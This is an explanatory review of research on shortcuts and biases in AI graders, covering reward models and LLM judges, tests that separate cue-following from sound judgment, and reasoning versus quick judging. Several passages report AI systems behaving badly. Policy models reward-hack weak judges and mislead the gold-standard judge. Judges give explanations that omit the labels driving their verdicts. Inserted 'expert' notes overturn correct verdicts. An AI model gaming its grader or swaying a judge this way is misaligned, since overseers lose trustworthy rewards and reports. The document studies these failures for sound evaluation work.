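The newer reward models penalise padded arithmetic solutions that the DeBERTa model rewarded, so length bias has reversed in at least one setting. All four newer models penalise hedging more heavily than DeBERTa did. They also still reward agreement with a mistaken user, though less often than DeBERTa did. Formatting still misleads reward models on hard pairs. Among LLM judges, the evidence of a strong preference for markdown comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and most formatting tests of the 2026 judges have included a definite error to find.

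Cheaper graders may bring some of these biases back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict in a single pass instead of writing text. Most are language models adapted for this purpose, and they cost about 37 times less to run than the 2026 LLM judges. Each of the eight was biased in at least three of twelve tests. Emotional tone had the strongest effect. When the clearer answer sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, so the less clear answer won more often than not. Some penalty for tone may be fair, since an angry solution to a mathematics problem may deserve a lower mark for style. All eight also changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places, which the 2026 LLM judges hardly did.

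## How can one tell a shortcut from a sound judgment?

Developers usually check a grader by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels, often human votes. A grader can agree with those labels often and still rely on cheap cues. If the labels are easy to predict from such cues, it can match them often without judging quality at all.

### How far can a grader get without reading?

Chen and colleagues measured how well surface form alone predicts the labels in public test sets. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedges, then tested them on held-out pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

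| Test set | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

A fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time, so it has no comparable figure. RewardBench tried to keep graders from succeeding by preferring long answers, but its control reversed the bias. The shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of its pairs, so a grader that always picks the shorter one beats chance. RM-Bench's figure was closest to chance, probably because it presents every pair at three levels of style.

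These figures give a better baseline than a coin flip. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 judges agreed with 79% to 85% of MT-Bench's human votes, so the best judge was about 18 points ahead of a predictor with no understanding and 35 ahead of a coin flip. The judges' Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop from the percentages to kappa, since 85% agreement on an even two-way split would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out.

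Graders that agree with human votes about equally well can also differ widely in their ability to spot errors. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar kappas with human votes (0.47 and 0.49). On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, they scored 0.28 and 0.88.

Consistency doesn't guarantee sound judgment either. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts. Yet Qwen chose one position in 69% of its verdicts and Gemini did so in 62.5%, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

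### Does the grader use the cue?

A grader may not use a cue even if that cue predicts the labels. Chen and colleagues fitted their predictors to labels from the set being tested, an advantage that an ordinary judge lacks. Only two combinations let them train a predictor on one set and test it on another, and in those it did much worse.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested the difference with judges that read logs of an AI agent playing a text game and had to name the step where it went wrong. In 310 of the 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, an accident of how the benchmark's developers had inserted the errors. Picking the last step with any reasoning was therefore almost always correct. Three general-purpose judges scored 56% to 59%, which suggests that they weren't using this cue. Four judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's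 labels each scored at least 99.7%.

Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, leaving the error where it was. The two general-purpose judges they retested lost 4 and 9 points of accuracy, while the fine-tuned ones lost between 31 and 99. The fine-tuned judges had clearly come to depend on where the reasoning stopped. But they rarely switched to the new last step, so a tester would have missed the problem by checking only whether their answers followed the cue, without also measuring accuracy.

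Another check is to score a grader only on the items that a surface predictor gets wrong. On a second benchmark, GPT-4.1 located 82 of 163 failures, and so did a classifier that saw the words of one step at a time. They had only 36 in common. GPT-4.1 was right on 57% of the failures that the classifier missed, so it was doing something the classifier could not.

### A test with two sides

Most tests of surface cues check that the verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter. Chen and colleagues argue that a test must also check that the verdict changes when a small edit changes the quality being graded. They call the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged *invariance*, and the share of meaningful edits that change it *sensitivity*.

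A grader can pass either half of the test without reading. If it always returns the same verdict, its invariance is 1 and its sensitivity is 0, and if it reverses its verdict after every edit, the scores are swapped. If it changes its verdict at random, equally often after either kind of edit, the two scores add up to 1. A sum well above 1 therefore shows that the grader responds to the difference between the two kinds of edit, but the separate scores are needed to tell which half is weak.

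The test used sentences that make scientific claims, and the judges graded whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits to these sentences widened a claim's scope, for example by extending "may improve performance in this basin" to all basins. Others made a claim more certain, for example by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, register or word order. One family of language models wrote the edits, another checked them, and a third judged them. But three people who didn't know which sentence was the original decided whether an edit had changed the claim.

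Because of this human check, Chen and colleagues dropped two kinds of edits that were meant to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning. One added padding, but some of it, such as "as is well known", asserted something new. The other added descriptive detail, and the annotators disagreed about whether that changes a claim. The invariance score therefore doesn't cover length.

Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90. Otherwise, a judge could look more sensitive merely because it changed its verdict more readily. Across seven judges, invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity 0.319, meaning that the judges rarely reacted to harmless edits but missed about two-thirds of the meaningful ones.

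| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| **Wider scope** | |
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general property | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| **Stronger commitment** | |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| **Harmless** | |
| Formatting, register or word order | 3% to 8% |

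The judges noticed edits that widened a claim's scope more often than edits that strengthened its commitment, by 38.3% to 26.2% on average. All seven judges showed this gap, though for one it was only 0.3 points. The two groups overlap, since judges noticed a missing condition more often than a wider population. The researchers afterwards tried another way of grouping the edits, which explained the differences slightly better. The most important result in practice is that the judges seldom object when a hedge is removed, because reward models already tend to favour unhedged answers.

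The best of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.56 and an invariance of 0.92. Its sensitivity was probably not just noise, even though it matched its own earlier grade only 41% of the time when it graded the same item again. Noise would also have changed its verdicts after harmless edits, and only 8% of them changed. At the other end of the ranking, Llama 4 Scout's two scores added up to 1.07, barely above what random changes would give.

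Most of the seven are small or inexpensive models, so stronger judges may do better. A judge may also detect a change that is too small to move its score across the cut-off. The results therefore measure how often the verdicts changed, which is what matters to someone using them, but not how much each judge understood.

### Labels attached to unchanged answers

A simpler way to isolate a cue is to leave the answers unchanged and swap labels attached to them. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, with one answer labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it had the newer date and in 42% when the labels were swapped, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was 16 percentage points. Both models explained their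 choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label. On pairs of short stories, the newer date shifted choices by 9 to 71 points, depending on the judge. Labelling the author as educated rather than uneducated shifted them by 8 to 74 points, and labelling the author as human rather than a language model shifted them by 7 to 45. Gender and ethnicity labels had small, inconsistent effects.

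The judges' explanations were a poor guide to which labels influenced their verdicts. Overall, the labels appeared in about 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories. Education appeared in 13% of Qwen3-235B's explanations for stories, although that label shifted its choices by 74 points. On factual questions, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of its explanations but shifted its choices by only 3 points.

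Some of these labels could be legitimate evidence. An answer dated 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a judge that can't check every fact may reasonably consider the date. This justification is much weaker for a short story, because the judge has the full text. Both papers also tested older models, and the newest judges may be less easily swayed.

A label can also change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) hid, revealed or swapped labels showing which summaries a language model had written. Even when the judges' choice stayed the same, their stated reasons tended to shift toward the label.

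Added text that states a verdict still easily sways some newer judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an agent had completed its task. They added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite of the judge's own earlier verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length.

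An expert's opinion is evidence, so some deference to it is reasonable. But deference is clearly a shortcut when the judge has already read the work carefully and reached the right conclusion in its own words, then defers to the note anyway. Another language model compared the judges' logs with and without the note and classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as this kind of *over-trust*, though the exact percentages depend on that model's classifications.

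### Right verdict, wrong reason

Asking a judge to explain its verdict isn't enough, because the explanation may leave out what drove it. The judge's own scores may not explain the verdict either. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four older judges to score answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five scores left between 26% and 90% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained. Some of this unexplained variation may be legitimate, since the judges were told to weigh the criteria differently for different subjects, which a single formula can't capture.

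Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, scored judges on the reasons for their objections. The judges reviewed answers that cited internet standards, which are technical documents that newer ones sometimes replace. A judge got credit for catching an outdated citation only if it said that the document had been replaced. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citations and objected to all 24 outdated ones, which would have earned a perfect score if every objection had counted, but it gave the right reason for only 11.

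Correct answers also helped to tell shortcuts from sound judgment. In the main test, Gemini saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document. It objected to 22 of 48 answers that correctly cited the newer document, but never because it thought that document was outdated. To catch judges that distrust any old document, Shah and colleagues also asked about a date before the replacement existed, which made the old citation correct. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also rejected 43 of the 48 old citations that were correct for the earlier date. It gave the right reason when it caught an outdated citation, so only the change of date revealed the shortcut.

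The main experiment tested whether judges would rely on an official record instead of reading the documents. The researchers deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed some outdated documents as still in force. They also included decoys, which were older documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced, so citing them was still correct.

| Judge | Caught without the record (of 24) | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the record and a warning | Decoys wrongly flagged (of 48): no record / record / warning |
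|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 / 0 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 / 0 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 / 4 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 / 0 / 1 |

This comes close to directly demonstrating a shortcut. Each judge had the same two documents in every condition, but with the record it missed errors that it had caught without it. Relying on the record made some sense, because nothing suggested that it was incomplete and it prevented false alarms on the decoys. A warning that the record might omit replacements restored most of the catches for three judges, but also most of the false alarms. Those judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, rather than weighing one against the other.

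Even the catches made without the record may not reflect careful checking. Every decoy the judges wrongly flagged in that condition had nearly the same title as the newer document, so the judges may have taken a similar title as a sign that a document had been replaced.

The judges raised no objection to most of the errors they missed, perhaps because they hadn't detected the conflict or had no way to report it. When Shah and colleagues added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of possible reasons, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 errors. No other judge chose it for more than three.

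### What a sound test needs

- **A baseline for noise.** Grade the same unchanged items several times and in both orders. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges changed 13.6% of their verdicts on a plain rerun at a setting that allows random variation.
- **A baseline for surface form.** Report how well a predictor that sees only surface features matches the labels, and how the grader does on the items that this predictor gets wrong.
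- **Edits of both kinds.** Include harmless edits and small meaningful ones, and have people confirm which are which. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) points out that some earlier tests simply assumed their edits were harmless.
- **Cues that move independently of quality.** Change one cue at a time, and record both whether verdicts follow it and whether accuracy falls.
- **Correct answers that look wrong.** An old citation that was valid on the date in question can expose a grader that rejects anything old.
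- **Credit for the right reason.** Let the grader report conflicting evidence, and don't count an objection as a catch if it names the wrong fault. A correct reason still needs the other checks, because it may not be what produced the verdict.

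## Do AI graders judge better when they spend more computation?

If graders rely on cheap cues to save effort, they should do so less often when careful judgment takes less effort or when they have more computation available. The rational inattention model also predicts that most of the improvement will come from pairs where the cue favours the worse answer. This is easy to test with many current language models because developers can switch their written reasoning on or off. The same network can then serve both as a reasoning judge and as a quick judge, which gives its verdict immediately or after a short explanation.

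### The same judge with and without reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared judging with and without explicit reasoning in three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models chose the better answer in RewardBench's pairs and saw each pair in both orders. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7%.

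| Type of pair | Quick judge | Reasoning judge | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 20% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 47% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 22% |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 83% |

Many Chat Hard examples pair a faithful answer with one that reads well but doesn't do what the user asked. Reasoning removed nearly half of the errors on Chat Hard but only a fifth in ordinary chat. This fits the theory's prediction, but only loosely, because Chat Hard pairs are difficult in other ways too.

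By the study's measure, the extra accuracy from reasoning required only 82% more total computation, because the total includes reading the question and both answers, which takes the same work with or without reasoning. Writing alone took between 3.6 and 7.3 times as much computation as it did without reasoning. Commercial providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so a developer's bill would probably rise by more than 82%.

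Other ways of spending computation on the same judge achieved less:

| Change to the quick judge | Average accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Combine three verdicts | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Show seven graded examples | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Add a rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Add a stronger model's answer for reference | 85.3% | 1.4, plus writing the reference |
| Switch reasoning on | 89.7% | 1.8 |

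Asking the judge three times tripled the computation but gained less than a point. Repetition averages out random errors, but it rarely corrects a judge that misreads a pair the same way each time.

The smallest model's results also show that extra computation helps only if the judge already has some ability at the task. The model's accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 64% to 83%, but on the Chat Hard and Safety pairs it stayed in both modes below the 50% expected from guessing.

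Jayarao and colleagues also tested how easily irrelevant changes swayed the 4-billion-parameter judge. They swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributed an answer to a named system or a social group, inserted an irrelevant sentence, or lengthened the worse answer. On average, the quick judge kept its verdict 85% of the time and the reasoning judge 91%. Lengthening the worse answer had the strongest effect in both modes, and the quick judge then kept its verdict 74% of the time and the reasoning judge 83%.

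A judge can become more consistent even if the cue influences it as much as before. In the log-odds formula, β multiplies the true difference in quality, and the cue then adds a constant. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 and the cue adds 1 in favour of the worse one. At β = 0.8, the total is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the judge favours the worse answer. At β = 2, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the judge favours the better answer, although the cue's effect is the same size. Reasoning could therefore improve consistency simply by making the judge better at recognising quality, and the bias would still decide close comparisons.

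### Where reasoning helps and where it doesn't

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Gains were largest in mathematics and coding, both in absolute terms and relative to the extra computation. On safety and knowledge questions, the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes made the judge worse. On the mixed data they used to study when to reason, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion one. The reasoning judges used about 19, 6.3 and 6.4 times as many tokens as the quick ones, respectively. These ratios are based on token counts, so they aren't comparable with the 82% above, which also includes the computation used for reading.

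In one of their examples, reasoning prevented a shortcut. The question asked how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second 7, so the correct answer is 8. The quick judge chose an answer that miscounted the 49, and praised its more detailed explanation. The reasoning judge did the calculation and chose the other answer.

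The opposite happened in a medical example about which tuning fork to use when testing a patient's sense of vibration. The quick judge chose the right answer, again praising its detail. The reasoning judge tried to work out the medical answer, got it wrong and chose the other response. The quick judge may have been lucky that its cue pointed to the right answer. But if a judge hasn't learned a fact, longer reasoning won't supply it, and a moderately reliable cue can then be a better guide than the judge's own attempt at the question. In mathematics and code, by contrast, everything needed for the verdict is in the text or follows from it.

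Zhang and colleagues also found many easy pairs on which reasoning was unnecessary. For example, both with and without reasoning, the grader rejected an answer that said Mars gets its colour from copper oxide instead of iron oxide. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, both modes were right on 93% of ordinary chat pairs, so almost all of the extra tokens there made no difference.

### When the judge's scores train another model

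Developers can test a judge by how well it agrees with a set of labels, but they also want to know what a model learns when the judge supplies its training reward. This is hard to measure because nobody knows the true quality of every answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using one strong judge as the standard. The paper defines an answer's quality as the score from 0 to 9 that gpt-oss-120b gives it after reasoning at length.

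This gold-standard judge first scored answers to a wide range of requests, giving about 164,000 training examples. Smaller Qwen3 judges then learned to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then practised on further examples, where a score $\hat{s}$ earned the reward

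$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

if the gold standard's score was $s$. An exact match earned 1, and an error of three points earned 0.89. A judge that failed to produce a valid score got −1, and most of the benefit of this second stage came from fewer badly formatted replies.

Each finished judge then supplied the reward for training three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Throughout training, the gold-standard judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new requests. If the training judge's scores rose while the gold-standard judge's fell, the model was reward hacking, meaning it was earning reward without improving at what the reward was supposed to measure.

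Liu and colleagues varied effort by asking the gold-standard judge to reason briefly, moderately or at length, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each kind of reasoning. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 on their scale when two judges give identical scores and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the gold standard |
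|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

The first 157 extra tokens added 6.1 points and the next 781 added 3.4, so each token in the second step added about a ninth as much. Part of the first gain may come from a difference in training data. The low-effort judge was trained on about 125,000 examples instead of 164,000, because the researchers removed cases where the gold-standard judge's score after brief reasoning differed from its score after long reasoning.

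Judged by agreement alone, reasoning hardly seems necessary. After training, a 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote no reasoning reached 87.82, above the medium-effort judge. With a rubric for each request, written by the gold-standard judge, it reached 89.72, above even the high-effort one. The training results were very different:

| Judge | Agreement | What the gold standard found in models trained with it |
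|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, low effort | 79.88 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium effort | 85.99 | Higher scores than with low effort, but below high effort |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold standard's examples | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, high effort | 85.94 | Rising scores |
| 8B, high effort | 89.34 | Rising scores |

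Non-reasoning judges of every size tested led to severe reward hacking by the end of training. Most of the models earned the maximum reward of 9 from the judge that trained them but received lower scores from the gold standard. With a larger judge, gold-standard scores peaked higher and collapsed later. A penalty for straying far from the original model, a common safeguard, didn't prevent the reward hacking.

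The two judges with agreement of 85.94 and 85.99 reproduced the gold standard's scores on ordinary answers almost equally well, and both reasoned before scoring. But only the one that had imitated the gold standard's reasoning led to rising scores. What a judge writes in its reasoning evidently matters, and agreement on a fixed test set doesn't reveal this because the set contains few of the unusual answers that a model comes to produce when it searches for whatever its judge overrates.

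Models trained against the high-effort judges scored well with the gold-standard judge by misleading it, so their rising scores are not evidence that more reasoning makes a judge hard to exploit. The high-effort judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning and may have learned to make the same mistakes, so answers that misled one would tend to mislead the other. The experiment does show that lower-effort judges failed even sooner, as measured by the imperfect gold-standard judge.

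High effort also took a lot of computation. The reasoning judge needed 32 graphics processors for about 120 hours, as many as the model it was training. Training was about six times slower when the judge compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

### When structure matters more than effort

The results on safety pairs in the study by Jayarao and colleagues suggest that the judges failed because their instructions didn't specify what to look for, rather than because they reasoned too little. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%, while a rubric without reasoning raised it to 95.3%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, reasoning made no difference and the rubric added 13 points. Whether a refusal is correct depends on a policy, and a judge can't use reasoning to work out the details of a policy it hasn't been given.

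Omissions present a similar difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied them in medical notes. Some doctors use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note. The researchers built 495 test pairs, each with a correct note and a copy containing one deliberate error. In 293 pairs, the copy left out a fact that the transcript established, such as an allergy. In the rest, it added or altered something.

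They tried eight versions of a quick judge that scored notes against the transcript, varying its instructions, the form of its answer and whether it voted once or eight times. The versions scored the flawed copy below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content (counting ties as half), but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. A judge can catch an invented symptom by checking that sentence against the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves nothing in the note to check.

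Fox and colleagues then compared more reasoning with a different procedure on 131 of the omission pairs. A separate model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge had to mark each fact as present in the note or missing from it.

| Judge | No reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions, one overall score | 57.0% | 67.0% |
| Carefully written instructions with eight examples | 63.5% | 64.9% |
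| Plain instructions plus a list of the facts | 63.4% | 69.9% |
| Separate verdict on each listed fact | 78.6% | not tested |

Reasoning improved the plain judge by 10 points and the carefully instructed one by hardly any. Giving a separate verdict on each listed fact worked better than either judge, with or without reasoning, and used no reasoning tokens in the checking step. The list itself accounts for only about a third of the improvement over the plain judge, since a judge that had the list but gave one overall score reached 63.4%. Most of the improvement came from having to answer a closed question about every fact. In terms of rational inattention, the procedure lets the judge find the decisive information with less attention, so it doesn't need more computation.

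The way the system combined the separate verdicts also mattered. A typical list had about 38 facts, so one omission lowered the share of facts present by less than 3 points, and many correct notes also lacked a minor fact or two. The researchers set a threshold on that share that caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the correct notes. Flagging any note that lacked a fact graded critical caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, at the same false-alarm rate. Both rules used the same verdicts, so the improvement required no extra computation from the judge.

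Spending more computation on reasoning can still help. An automatic search for better instructions had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check each one within a single reply. Without room to reason, the judge couldn't carry out those steps and ranked 54.6% of the omission pairs correctly, compared with 66.9% when it had room. On the full test set, the judge with room to reason caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct ones, compared with 24.6% and 2.7% for the separate checks with the critical-fact rule. The single reply also cost about a tenth as much per note, because the separate checks require another model to extract the facts and grade their importance, even though the checking step itself uses no reasoning tokens.

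Fox and colleagues built their test from lists of facts, which might favour a judge that works from such a list. They point out that a simpler method with independently written prompts did about as well on the same pairs, ranking 80.1% correctly. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the separate checks and the best overall-score judge disagreed, without knowing which system had produced which judgment, and agreed with the checks every time. However, the doctor co-wrote the paper, and ten notes is a small sample. None of the methods could reliably detect an omission if the note mentioned the fact elsewhere, however long the judge reasoned.

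In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026), Rao and Callison-Burch tested three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at several levels of effort. They compared 5,003 judgments on individual rubric criteria with human ratings, using material that ranged from chemistry answers to student essays. They also tested two decision models, which write no reasoning. One of them, Jev, made all the judgments for six cents.

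High effort raised Gemini's cost from about $20 to a little over $42 and Luna's by about a quarter, but it changed none of the study's main conclusions. The three language models were significantly more accurate than Jev in 4 of 27 comparisons at their default settings and in 2 at high effort. When Jev was confidently wrong on a criterion with several levels, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time at the default setting and 97.2% at high effort. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have done so about half as often.

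Scores for essays by English learners show why more computation might not help. Human raters gave 36% of their scores at the top two levels, while none of the three language models gave more than about 4% there. The models' scores matched the human ones exactly in 14% to 30% of cases, compared with 51% for one human rater measured against the others. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention. A judge that isn't told how generous to be can reason carefully about an essay and still give it the wrong level. This explanation is tentative, because the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was given the same criteria and matched the human scores 51% of the time, and the researchers can't explain why. Nearly half of the human scores also fell exactly between two levels before rounding.

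None of these runs switched reasoning off, so they test only the effect of adding effort to a fairly high starting point. Their results are compatible with the large gains from reasoning in the small Qwen3 judges. The first few hundred tokens may produce most of the gain, as they did for the judges that Liu and colleagues trained.

### Spending a fixed budget

Since reasoning changes only some verdicts, a developer with a limited budget would like to buy it only for the comparisons that need it. A router is a small model that makes this choice. Zhang and colleagues write the problem as follows. Let $z$ be a comparison, consisting of a question and two answers, and let $a$ be 1 if the router sends it to the reasoning judge and 0 if it sends it to the quick one. Let $r(z,a)$ be 1 if the resulting verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $c(z,a)$ be its cost. The routing rule π should solve

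$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(z,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(z,a)] \le C$$

where $C$ is the average amount the developer can spend on a comparison. The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on each unit of cost. If $p_1(z)$ and $p_0(z)$ are the chances that the reasoning and quick judges are right, the best rule is to reason whenever

$$p_1(z) - p_0(z) > \lambda\,[c(z,1) - c(z,0)]$$

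Training raises λ when the router overspends and lowers it towards zero when the budget isn't binding.

Suppose a quick verdict takes 1 unit of computation and a reasoned one takes 6. Reasoning raises accuracy from 75% to 95% in the 30% of comparisons that involve mathematics, and from 85% to 86% in the rest. The budget allows an average of 2.5 units per comparison, which is enough to use reasoning in 30% of comparisons.

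| Policy | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 1 | 82.0% |
| Reason about a random 30% | 2.5 | 84.0% |
| Reason about mathematics only | 2.5 | 88.0% |
| Always reason | 6 | 88.7% |

Each unit of computation used for reasoning adds 4 points of accuracy in mathematics and 0.2 elsewhere, so any λ between 0.2 and 4 produces the third policy, which reasons only about mathematics comparisons. This policy gains 6.0 of the possible 6.7 points with 30% of the extra computation. If reasoning made the judge worse on the other comparisons, the router would be more accurate than a judge that always reasoned.

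Zhang and colleagues built RACER, a router that chooses between a quick judge and a reasoning judge. On data similar to its training data, RACER matched the accuracy of always reasoning with roughly half the computation. In a test with Llama models, the quick judge scored 67.3%, and the reasoning judge scored 79.9% with 4.1 times as much computation. RACER scored 80.4% with about 2.5 times as much computation as the quick judge. On benchmarks it hadn't trained on, RACER still did better than choosing at random when to reason, and it beat the best of three earlier routing methods by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

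Asking the judge whether it needs to reason doesn't save computation. The request attached no penalty to answering yes, and the Qwen3 judges did so more than 99% of the time, so they used as much computation as judges that always reasoned.

Instead of using a router, a cascade has the quick judge answer everything and sends only its less confident verdicts to the expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with a decision model first and a language model second. With Jev as the quick judge, the cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of nine test sets. But it was never more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the test answers to choose the confidence threshold.

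Routing pairs between a quick judge and a reasoning judge improves accuracy only slightly, because it can beat constant reasoning only where the quick judge is right and the reasoning judge is wrong. Such cases can be rare. In Jayarao and colleagues' Qwen3 results on Chat Hard pairs, the reasoning judge alone was right on 22.5% and the quick judge alone on 4.0%, so a perfect router would beat constant reasoning by at most 4 points. On ordinary chat, only 2.7% of pairs needed reasoning, so routing mainly saves money.

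Developers can also spend a budget on asking the same judge several times and averaging its scores. If the judge's score for answer $i$ varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the average of $n_i$ runs has a variance of $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. One more run reduces this by about $\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$. The total variance is smallest when that reduction is the same for every answer, which gives

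$$n_i = N\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

for a budget of $N$ runs. Survey statisticians know this rule as Neyman allocation. Take 100 answers, of which 80 have a standard deviation of 0.5 and 20 have a standard deviation of 2, and a budget of 800 runs. Eight runs each would give a total variance of 2.5 + 10 = 12.5. The rule assigns 5 runs to each steady answer and 20 to each variable one, for a total of 4 + 4 = 8. Equal treatment would need 1,250 runs to do as well.

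In practice the developer has to estimate each $\sigma_i$ from two or three trial runs, so the allocation is rough. If the developer only needs to pick the better of two answers, more runs help only while the scores are close enough for noise to reverse their order. More importantly, the rule deals only with random error. A judge that always overrates a confident tone will give a confident wrong answer nearly the same score every time, and the developer will conclude from the low variance that no more runs are needed. In the clinical study, asking a judge eight times instead of once improved its ranking of omission pairs by an average of only 3.6 points.

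### When the router follows a surface cue

A router has to use little computation, so it can't examine answers as carefully as the judge whose use it limits. RACER's router receives only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the content and style of the question and the two answers. It can easily learn that equations and code call for reasoning, but it is much less likely to detect a single wrong figure in a friendly paragraph about household budgets. It would send that comparison to the quick judge, which is also more likely to overlook the error and reward the tone. If that happens, the same misleading cue will have caused both the wrong choice of judge and the wrong verdict.

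Zhang and colleagues designed RACER to cope with new material that differs from its training data. During training, it gives extra weight to comparisons that the judge got wrong. In the main benchmark tests, each of these counted about 2.7 times as much as a correct one. A related option gives extra weight to comparisons that take more computation. When the new material took more computation to judge than the training data, a router with that option stayed within its computation budget but was less accurate. Both methods only reweight existing training examples, so they give the router no particular protection against authors who find a new way to make a flawed answer look simple.

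A quick judge's confidence can also be misleading, because an error it misses does not lower its confidence. On the English learners' essays, Jev's confidence was unrelated to whether its verdict was right, so a cascade could not use it to decide which essays to pass on.

A developer can check for such failures by sending a small random sample of the quick verdicts to the reasoning judge, regardless of the router's decision or the confidence score. If 10 of 200 verdicts change, the two judges probably disagree on between 3% and 9% of the comparisons left to the quick judge. The sample won't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

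## What happens when a model is trained against a grader with shortcuts?

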